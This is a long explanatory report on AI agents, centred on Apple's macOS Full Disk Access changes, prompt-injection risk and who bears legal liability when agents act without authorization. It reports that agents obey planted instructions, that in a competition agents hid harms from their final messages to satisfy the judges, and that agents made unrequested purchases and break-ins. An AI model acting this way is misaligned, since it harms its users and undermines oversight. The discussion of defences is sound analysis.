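The 1 percent in these calculations is an assumption. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides one measurement of how consistent models are. It is a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly.

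The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Part of the drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each 97 percent reliable will all be right only about 89 percent of the time. The five models also got every group right at least once in four tries, so their errors reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

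Some other models did far worse. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. A company that picks a small, fast model to save money on routine tasks could therefore get a much less reliable agent, even if a demonstration goes perfectly.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots may therefore plan a sale correctly and then misread which box is ticked. Because errors cluster in visual tasks, a single average error rate would overstate the risk for an agent that only handles text and understate it for one that has to read a screen.

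The exam is a weak guide to agents in other respects. Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that the scores would reflect the model and not the tools around it, so no model had to continue from an earlier mistake. They also selected questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on easy questions picked at random. A step in a real errand may be easier than counting mugs, and an agent can sometimes check its work against a website or a receipt.

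### Checking what an agent did

Apple also warned that agents are hard to test and audit. Many users read only the agent's final message, and in the prompt injection competition agents could satisfy the judges by not mentioning the harm in that message. Most agents keep a record of the tools they used, which would reveal many of these cases. But Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and a user who has to read every step gains little by delegating the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before their release, reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

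## What Apple does about agents on its own devices

Apple can't make another company's model less likely to deceive people or be tricked, but it controls the operating system on which that company's agent runs. It announced new limits on what Mac apps can read a month before it filed its warning, and released a test version of them two weeks after the filing. These decisions are better evidence of how seriously Apple takes agents than the filing is, because changing permissions on the Mac takes engineering time and annoys developers and customers, while adding a cautious sentence to an annual report takes almost no effort.

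### How a Mac app gets access to data

macOS, the Mac's operating system, treats some of a user's data as private and requires apps to get the user's consent before they reach it. Apple introduced the current form of this system, called Transparency, Consent and Control, in 2018, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025).

Suppose the bicycle seller installs an agent on a Mac and asks it to find photographs of the bicycle. When the agent's program tries to open a file in the Documents folder, macOS identifies the app responsible and checks whether the seller has already given that app access to the folder. If not, macOS pauses the request and shows a prompt where the seller can allow or refuse it.

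Consent for Documents covers only that folder. Apple's security guide also lists the Desktop, Downloads, iCloud Drive and network drives as places that apps need consent to open. Contacts have their own prompt, which includes the app's reason for asking. An agent that tries to search all of these therefore triggers a series of prompts, and the seller can refuse any of them.

Full Disk Access replaces most of that series with one setting. An app that has it can read nearly all of a user's data, including mail, messages and browsing history, without macOS asking again. The user has to turn it on in System Settings. An app can't bring up a prompt for it and can only open the right page and explain what to do. Full Disk Access doesn't override the file system's own rules on who may read a file, and since macOS 27 (Golden Gate), an app that has it can no longer rewrite the user's privacy settings,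 according to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post on the Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog.

Agents can also inherit this access. When a user types a command into Terminal, the Mac's app for text commands, macOS applies Terminal's privacy settings to any program the command starts. Someone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago, probably without thinking about AI, has in effect given the same access to any agent that runs there.

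A separate setting lets an app operate other apps, which an agent needs to click through them as a person would. In macOS 27.2 this was a single switch called Device Control and Data Access. Apple said it allowed actions including sending email, recording the screen and monitoring the keyboard (quoted in Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*).

Apple restricts agents more on the iPhone than on the Mac. Gruber (2026) points out in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that Muse can't read Apple's mail app or iMessage conversations on the iPhone, even if the user agrees to everything it asks for, because Apple offers no permission for that. Muse's iPhone app runs in a sandbox and spent a full week in September at the top of the App Store. Gruber (2026) explains in *I'll Wait* that the more powerful Mac version comes from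 the web because the Mac App Store either bars apps that do what it does or requires special approval that is hard to get. Apple therefore has the least oversight of third-party agents on the Mac, where they can do the most.

An App Store rule requires developers to disclose that they share personal data with another company's AI and to get permission first, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. The rule does little about the Mac version of Muse, because apps downloaded from the web don't go through App Store review.

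### The October notice

On October 2, 2026, Apple told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access, a Mac setting, so that users who want to give an app this much access "can only do so with very explicit user action." Apple wrote that the setting exists to let backup apps work, but that some developers were using it in ways that could expose everything on a Mac without users fully understanding this. It said a communication app with such access also compromises the privacy of the people its user writes to. Apple expected the risks to "grow substantially" as agents became more capable and autonomous.

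Apple was blunter in the notice than in its filing a month later, because it said that developers were already overusing the permission. It did not name them.

Several Mac writers connected it with Muse. Jason Aten had written in Inc. that Muse read and uploaded private messages without permission. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing. Muse needs Full Disk Access to read the Messages database, and Meta said it also needs the Messages Connector, which Aten claimed to have declined. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access at some point. If Johnson is right, macOS enforced its rules correctly but a technology columnist misunderstood the settings, which is a fair argument for making them clearer.

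Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple gave no release date or technical details. The lack of detail worried developers. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) called the idea that Full Disk Access was for backup apps "nonsense". On one of Voorhees's Macs, the apps with this permission included launchers, a news reader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and a Madden football game. Voorhees feared that Apple might restrict the permission to certain kinds of apps and so harm many that have nothing to do with AI, but conceded that "Apple's concerns about agents are well-founded."

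Ordinary apps often ask for all of a user's data because macOS gives them no way to ask for less. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of SpamSieve, Tsai's own spam filter, which needs a user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, yet has to request Full Disk Access. Tsai argues that users learn to accept such requests as normal, which makes it easier for a dishonest app to get the same access under a pretext.

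Gruber shared the worry about losing useful apps but focused on nontechnical users, who by Gruber's estimate are most of the roughly 150 million people using Macs. Many of them assume that a Mac protects them from anything truly dangerous because their iPhone does, so they click OK on every request. Gruber asked Apple store employees to get in touch if such users were bringing in complaints about agents. Apple hasn't published an answer, which would help show how common the problem is.

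### What Apple released in November

Apple answered most of the technical questions on November 16, when it released the second test version of macOS 27.3 to developers. Users who turn on Full Disk Access for an app can now limit the app to folders they choose. Tsai (2026) describes the steps in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The default button is "Choose Folders." Anyone who instead clicks "Bypass System Protections" must click a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach, then turn the access on, enter a password and confirm.

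Apple also split the permission for controlling other apps in two. Accessibility is for software that helps people with disabilities, and System & App Protection Override is for automation. Users can specify which apps an agent may control, for example by giving it access to Mail but not Messages (Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, quoted by Hackett). They can also make an app ask each time it needs access (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). An indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another, and some testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, even for a harmless app that arranges windows.

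Apple kept Full Disk Access available to apps of every kind, so Voorhees's fear did not come true. Gruber thought the changes gave users more control. Viticci (2026) suggested in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that the changes might even help other companies' agents, because people who distrust Meta or OpenAI could now try an agent on a single folder.

If the bicycle seller's agent could open only a folder of bicycle photographs, it couldn't leak a tax return, even if it made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions.

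But the new choices apply only to new requests. If a user gave Muse Full Disk Access in September, Muse keeps it after the update, and the settings show a warning symbol beside it. Apple may have wanted to avoid breaking millions of working setups, which is sensible. It probably doesn't regard every existing grant as an emergency, since it didn't ask users to confirm them again.

Apps still can't tell macOS which folders they need or find out which ones they got, so a developer has to write instructions and the user has to follow them through several screens. Apple advises users who aren't sure what to choose to contact the developer, which for an agent means asking its maker how much access it should have. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubted that apps would handle every combination of choices or that users would understand what each one implied. A seller who picks the wrong folder twice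 may well give up and grant access to everything.

### What a consent prompt can and can't prevent

A clear permission prompt works best against excessive access, the problem Apple described in October. It can stop a user from accidentally giving an agent ten years of messages. Letting the user choose which folders the agent can access also limits the damage from every other kind of failure.

macOS doesn't prevent an agent from misusing access that the user meant to give. If the seller allows an agent into the Documents folder to find a receipt, the agent can also read the divorce papers stored there. The seller also can't let the agent read files without letting it change them. Tsai wants a read-only option, which would also reduce the risk Apple describes of actions that are hard to undo, because an agent that can't write to a folder can't delete the only copy of a photograph.

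Apple's controls also don't prevent an agent from concealing what it does. One of Tsai's complaints in October was that users can't see what an app did with its access. An app could request access to read mail and then use it to interfere with the user's backups. The November menu bar indicator is a small improvement, but it shows only that one app is controlling another and falls far short of a log that the agent can't edit.

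Planted instructions are harder still to stop. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains the danger using programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. Someone who controls the untrusted content may be able to trick the assistant into sending the private data to a stranger. Each part is harmless enough alone, and removing any one blocks that theft.

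The November controls reduce the private data an agent can read, but they don't restrict its exposure to untrusted content or its ability to send data out. Tsai blocks most apps from using the network, and so worries less about what they can read. An agent whose model runs on its developer's servers would stop working if its network access were blocked. Blocking untrusted content would be just as difficult for an agent that has to read buyers' replies.

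Some of the data isn't on the Mac. Meta says that in the keyboard sale, Muse got Matt Robb's address through permissions on the Marketplace profile. No macOS setting controls what an agent does with an account on Meta's own service.

### Controls outside the model

Apple has given developers advice on what permissions don't cover. At its 2026 developer conference, one of its security engineers cited Willison's trifecta in a session on agents. In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley summarizes the approach as using deterministic guardrails as the baseline and probabilistic ones as reinforcement. A deterministic guardrail is a fixed rule in ordinary software. For example, the program running the bicycle agent could block any message containing the home address until the seller presses a button. A probabilistic guardrail, such as training the model to ignore suspicious text,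 works most of the time.

Putting the fixed rule first makes sense because every model in the prompt injection competition obeyed planted text at least sometimes, and a rule outside the model still holds after the model has been fooled. But the rule only helps with problems that someone anticipated. An agent could get around a rule about the address, for example, by sending directions from the nearest station.

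Apple's advice is useful only if developers can follow it easily. *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question on Apple's developer site, asks whether an app can mark an action as needing the user's explicit approval before Siri AI carries it out, using a standard screen, or whether each developer has to build one. It also asks how to keep the model from performing irreversible actions by itself. A standard safeguard in the operating system would address that part of Apple's warning better than more prompts about folders.

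Microsoft's controls for businesses, which can restrict or stop an agent, go further. They fit Satya Nadella's view of agents as an insider risk. An insider, such as a payroll clerk, already has access, so measures that keep outsiders out don't help. Companies instead give the clerk access only to the payroll files, log what the clerk does, and make sure they can cancel the account within minutes. All three measures can be applied to agents without knowing why an agent misbehaved.

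The comparison has limits. Fear of losing a job or going to prison may deter a clerk, but an agent has no comparable reason to hold back. A flaw in a model also affects every agent that runs on it, unlike dishonesty in a single clerk.

A household has no security department either. Apple's November controls let Mac users narrow an agent's access and switch it off, which are versions of the first and third measures, but give them almost nothing like the log.

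### What Siri AI can do

Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, is already partly an agent. It can take actions in apps across the system, and Apple has demonstrated its Passwords app changing login details on a user's behalf. Scientific American concluded that the new abilities bring all three parts of the trifecta together on one phone. Encryption protects data from outsiders, but it doesn't solve this problem because Siri has to read the data to be useful.

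However, as John Ternus told investors on November 2, Siri AI mostly waits for a request. A user can ask Siri to send a message, but Apple had not released anything that would handle the whole bicycle sale, including two days of dealing with buyers. This limits how far a mistake can spread before somebody notices. Planted text is still a risk, because a single request to summarize the morning's mail can expose Siri to whatever strangers have written in it.

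Ternus reportedly wants Apple's AI work to move faster. Mark Gurman wrote in Bloomberg's Power On newsletter on November 8 that Ternus had held a private meeting about the pace of that work and wanted Siri to handle tasks without constant instructions, according to *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026). *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent* (Feeley, 2026) relays a November 19 Bloomberg report that Apple was in the early stages of developing an autonomous assistant and had considered introducing it as early as the end of 2027. Apple's job postings also mentioned a proactive agent, and they are harder to dismiss than an account of a private meeting.

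These reports are consistent with the warning, since Apple can worry about the risks of agents and still want to sell them. But they weaken the idea that Apple considers agents too dangerous to offer, and they make the filing's passage on Apple's own agents look more like preparation for a product than a discussion of a remote possibility.

### Caution or commercial interest

Apple will soon compete with the agents it is restricting, so its motives matter to anyone who treats its conduct as evidence that agents are dangerous. The clearest sign of a commercial interest is that Siri AI doesn't go through the same process. Viticci notes that it has access comparable to Full Disk Access without the same prompts, and doesn't appear in that part of System Settings.

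| | Another company's agent, macOS 27.2 | Another company's agent, macOS 27.3 test version | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No Full Disk Access until the user turns it on | The same | Access to apps unless the user excludes them |
| Ways to limit broad access | None once Full Disk Access is on | The user can choose folders and apps | The user can exclude apps |
| Warnings before broad access | Brief text in System Settings | A confirmation for each type of data, then a password | Not part of the Full Disk Access process |

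The timing also looks suspicious. Tsai writes that the problems with Full Disk Access were clear when Apple introduced it eight years ago, and that it had hardly changed since, despite many bug reports. But Apple acted within weeks of Muse reaching the top of its App Store. In October, Tsai complained that Apple offered no safe way to share a little data with a competing product, only a way to share everything, which it then discouraged people from using.

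The timing doesn't show whether Apple was responding to the danger or to the competition, because both arrived together. Full Disk Access, which had mostly served backup programs, became riskier once millions of people could give it to software that reads strangers' messages and acts on them. Apple would have had reason to respond that September even if it had never sold an assistant. Its response also made limited sharing possible, which addresses part of Tsai's complaint and may bring rival agents more users. If Apple had mainly wanted to keep those agents out, it could have reserved Full Disk Access for backup apps, as many developers feared it would.

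Heer expects Apple to keep favoring Siri but doubts that protecting it was the reason for the new controls. The effect on rivals could be the same either way. Heer argues that Siri has nearly the whole assistant market on Apple's devices without having beaten any competitors, and that this lack of competition helps explain why it was poor for so long. Thompson (2026), who had been happy with Apple's closed system for years, writes in *Apple and a Hacker’s Future* that its protections feel like limitations now that there is AI worth using. Feeley predicts that Apple will eventually charge other companies' agents for access, as it charges commission in the App Store. This is speculation, but the App Store, which opened with a 30 percent commission, is a real precedent.

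The European Union has turned the same question into a legal dispute. Gruber writes that the EU wants to use the Digital Markets Act to make Apple give other companies' apps access to mail and encrypted messages on the iPhone. Apple's security objection to such rules has some merit, since no iPhone user today can give Muse those messages by mistake. Apple also loses something by withholding Siri AI from some places because of the rules, which suggests that the objection is sincere, though a company might accept that loss to put pressure on regulators.

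Privacy is a good explanation for the new prompts but a weaker one for Siri's exemption. Apple can reasonably say that its customers have already chosen to trust it with their data. But an instruction planted in an email works on any assistant that obeys it, no matter which company made the assistant, and Apple's engineers have taught developers about that danger. Apple could make its case much stronger by showing users what Siri AI read and did, and by letting other companies' apps request access to a single folder through a standard prompt. It could do both without giving Muse anyone's messages.

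## Who is legally responsible when an agent acts without authorization

Reporters disagree on whether Apple's warning about legal liability referred to agents acting without authorization. *苹果发出警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 每经网, links lawsuits directly to third-party agents that get out of control. Either way, the size of the risk depends on whether the law would make Apple pay for what another company's software did.

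Suppose an iPhone owner asks a non-Apple AI agent for the price of an espresso machine. The agent signs in to the owner's account at an online shop whose terms ban AI agents, finds the machine for $600 and buys it without the owner's permission. The loss could fall on the owner, the agent's maker, Apple or the shop.

An AI agent can't pay damages. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else, and software is not a person or a company. Courts ask who used the software, who made it and what each of them promised.

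### The owner and the shop

The shop would first argue that it has a valid contract with the agent's owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, supports much of that argument. It defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates or responds to an action without a person reviewing it, and it provides that such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they were doing. This is settled law, so a shop doesn't need a clerk to approve each online order.

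It is less clear whether this order was the owner's. Under the act, an electronic record binds a person only if it was that person's act, which the shop can prove in any way. The shop would point to the owner's password and saved card. The owner would answer that asking for a price isn't placing an order. The act's drafters wrote in their comments that a program is a tool and that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

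The act lets an individual cancel a mistaken order placed with another party's program if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have used them. This rule fits someone who types 11 instead of 1, but it fits the espresso machine order poorly because the owner's own software made the mistake and most shops show a summary before the final click. It is untested whether a summary seen only by the agent counts as a chance to correct the error.

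Contract law may help the customer if the shop knew or had reason to know about the mistake. An order for 60 espresso machines to a one-bedroom apartment might give the shop reason to know, but an order for one would not. When both sides use software, it is harder to say what either of them knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at an AI company writes the step in which an agent decides to buy something.

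Most disputes of this size would end with a return. Consumers in the EU can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, even if an agent made it. US law gives no such general right, so the owner depends on the shop's policy or the card company. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but the cap applies to use by another person who had no authority, so it more clearly covers theft than a purchase by software the cardholder installed. Apple Pay makes unauthorized purchases less likely by requiring a face scan, fingerprint or passcode, but an agent that uses a card saved in the shop's account avoids that step.

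### The agent's maker

The owner might next try to recover the $600 from the company that made the agent. The best-known case on a company's responsibility for what its AI told a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said travelers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on Air Canada's website said the opposite, and the airline refused the refund.

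Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

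The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, but it rests on the conventional reasoning that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website. In the espresso case, that reasoning would apply to the shop if its chatbot had quoted the wrong price, and to the agent's maker if the maker had promised that the agent never buys anything without approval. It doesn't cover cases where an agent does something nobody asked for but breaks no promise. The maker's obvious defense there would be the one Meta gave for Muse in the keyboard sale, that the user had granted the permissions.

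A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The owner would still have to prove that the maker was careless or broke a promise. US courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses, and the maker's terms of service probably limit its liability. A $600 claim against a large AI company is therefore weak unless thousands of customers can sue together.

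### Does the user's permission count if the site objects?

The shop may also have a complaint, because its terms ban agents. Its most threatening option would be to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, passed in 1986. The act forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. A company that sues under it must also show that the intruder obtained information and that the company lost at least $5,000 within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The loss from one espresso machine would be far below $5,000, so the test case is between two companies.

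Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop. In a letter on October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that it was not authorized to enter customers' accounts with "disguised or obscured" agents. Amazon sued four days later. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of passing off automated activity as human browsing, and Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

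Customers had given Perplexity's AI agent access to their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had prohibited that access. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a site can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On March 9, 2026, a district court found that Amazon was likely to win and barred Perplexity's agent from the store. The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

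The appeal judges struggled with the analogy. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. According to a report on Stockopedia, another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The judges ruled for Perplexity on August 4, largely because of how its assistant works. When a customer asks the assistant to shop, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the customer's own browser carries out. On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's computers never contacted Amazon's. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person." They therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon using the assistant.

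This let the court avoid the hardest question in the dispute, which was whether Amazon's objection outweighed the customers' permission. That question matters only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the *Power Ventures* court had concentrated on authorization and assumed there was access. The new ruling distinguishes that case without overturning it, so a site owner's objection can still prevail when a company's own servers access the site.

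The judges were also reluctant to extend a criminal hacking law to the assistant, since customers could then be criminals for using it to shop on Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also welcomed the ruling but stressed that it is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence).

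The espresso case could therefore depend on where the agent runs, which the iPhone owner never sees. An agent that works through a browser on the phone resembles Comet. Muse runs in the cloud, so when it shops, it may contact the shop from a machine the user doesn't own. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't relay their requests through the customer's computer. Apple would have an advantage if it built an agent that ran mainly on the phone, where much of its software already runs for privacy reasons.

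The court's reasoning, which assumed that the user directed the assistant, is also harder to apply when the user didn't want the act. The iPhone owner never meant to buy anything. If the agent had entered a part of the site that the owner hadn't sent it to, nobody might be liable under the CFAA, because the owner might lack the intent it requires, the software isn't a person, and its maker might not have "accessed" anything. No customer was involved in the break-ins during AI companies' own tests, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the company intended its agent to enter.

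### Amazon turns to contract law

The case isn't over. The August decision concerned only a temporary order, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another Amazon attempt to block Perplexity on September 10. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. Because the ruling depended on what those servers do, the hacking claim could revive if Amazon proves a material discrepancy.

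The amended complaint relies more on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. LinkedIn won on contract grounds against the data company hiQ, which had persuaded the same court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

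Contract law is less reassuring for an iPhone owner than the August ruling, because the owner agreed to the shop's terms when opening the account and may have broken them by sending in an agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear below McCarthy's, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is "off the hook." Goldman worries that sites will write more bans on agents and that people will break them without knowing. Goldman also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that site owners need some legal power to keep out attackers.

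Amazon has so far acted against the companies behind agents, not its own customers. On September 20 it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Customers saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. According to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), the dispute is also about who controls the customer relationship once agents do the buying. Blocking is quicker than a lawsuit, and a shop that merely dislikes agents will usually choose it. It works only if the shop can recognize the agent, which is why Amazon wants agents to identify themselves.

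### Apple as the platform

US law gives Apple considerable protection because it didn't write the agent or sell the espresso machine. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a company as the publisher of material that others supply. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app sued Apple for letting it into the App Store. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked the claims about hosting the app.

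It did not block the claims about Apple's own statements on how safe the App Store is. Those failed because the plaintiffs hadn't given enough detail, which a better-prepared plaintiff could provide. The decision isn't binding precedent, and it concerned an app that stole money, not one that carried out a request incorrectly. Still, it suggests that Apple could face more liability for its own promises than for other companies' code. John Ternus told investors on November 2 that Siri can use personal data in a very secure and private way that nobody else can access, according to IT之家. Statements like that help sell iPhones, and a plaintiff would quote them after a leak.

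In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over children's purchases inside apps. Apple had often not told parents that entering a password to approve one purchase also allowed more purchases for the next 15 minutes. This precedent fits best if an agent spends money through the App Store, because Apple billed those purchases itself, whereas the shop billed for the espresso machine. It was also a settlement, not a court ruling. Still, the complaint was about a permission that was broader than the person giving it understood, and agents raise the same problem.

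If the agent were Apple's own, Apple would have the maker's legal responsibility. It would struggle to argue that someone else had supplied the agent's words and actions, so Section 230 would protect it much less, if at all. Apple would be responsible for what the agent told customers, much as Air Canada was, and the California law would bar it from arguing in its defense that the software acted autonomously. Apple's terms might still limit how much it owed, and the owner would still have to explain what the agent had permission to do.

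### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will soon make it easier to sue over faulty software, but it won't cover the espresso machine purchase. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. An agent released in September stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until that country passes its own law.

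Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can take into account the product's ability to keep learning and its security against attack.

The damage must be injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. An agent's maker could therefore be liable if the agent deleted the only copy of somebody's family photographs, but not if it wasted $600. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

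Several companies can count as the producer:

- The developer of the agent is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells it under its own name.
- A company that supplied a defective component, such as the underlying model, can be liable as well.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorized representative there.
- An online marketplace can be liable if it presents the product as though it were the supplier, and then fails to name a responsible company within a month of a victim's request.

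Apple would clearly be the manufacturer of its own agent, even if the model came from another company. It would probably avoid liability for someone else's agent in the App Store as long as customers could see who had made the agent and Apple could identify a company for them to sue.

Two rules bear on other parts of Apple's warning. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party contributed to the damage. If an agent was defective because it obeyed instructions a stranger had planted, the stranger's role wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. This would help a victim when an agent's summary left something out and only the developer has the full log. No court has yet applied either rule to an AI agent.

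| Who might bear the $600 | Another company's agent | Apple's own agent | State of US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone owner | Likely, if the owner let the agent buy things; arguable if not | The same | Programs can form contracts: settled. An agent that exceeds its instructions: untested |
| Agent's maker | If it broke a promise or was careless, subject to its terms | Apple, on the same grounds | Companies answer for their own statements: settled. Unrequested actions: untested |
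| Apple as platform | Unlikely, unless its own statements misled the owner | Apple answers as maker | Some protection for hosting apps: settled. Agents: untested |
| Shop | If it accepts a return or had reason to know of the mistake | The same | Ordinary mistakes: settled. Mistakes by software: mostly untested |

### What insurers will cover

Businesses normally insure themselves against lawsuits, but some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a broader exclusion for policies that cover executives and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use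 of AI. Professional-error cover matters more for agents than general liability cover does, because an agent's mistakes usually cause financial loss rather than injury.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake.

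A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $50,000 through an agent:

10,000 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $500,000

If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, which would total $1 million. If every business uses the same model, and the 1 in 1,000 chance is that a flaw in it hits all of them together, the average is still $500,000 a year. But in the year the flaw hits, the insurer owes $500 million and would go bankrupt if it had based its premiums on the average.

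The exclusions suggest that insurers don't trust their estimates of that shared risk and don't want to cover it by accident in policies they priced for something else. Some insurers do cover AI failures, with limits and an assessment of the particular system. Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a company called Armilla. An insurer may also exclude a risk from one policy so that it can charge for it in another, as insurers did with cyberattacks.

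Apple can pay for most lawsuits without insurance, but a small company that makes an iPhone agent can't. If that company's insurance excludes AI and its agent harms thousands of people, the victims may collect very little even if they win in court. Their lawyers would then have a strong reason to sue Apple and test how far its legal protection as a platform extends.
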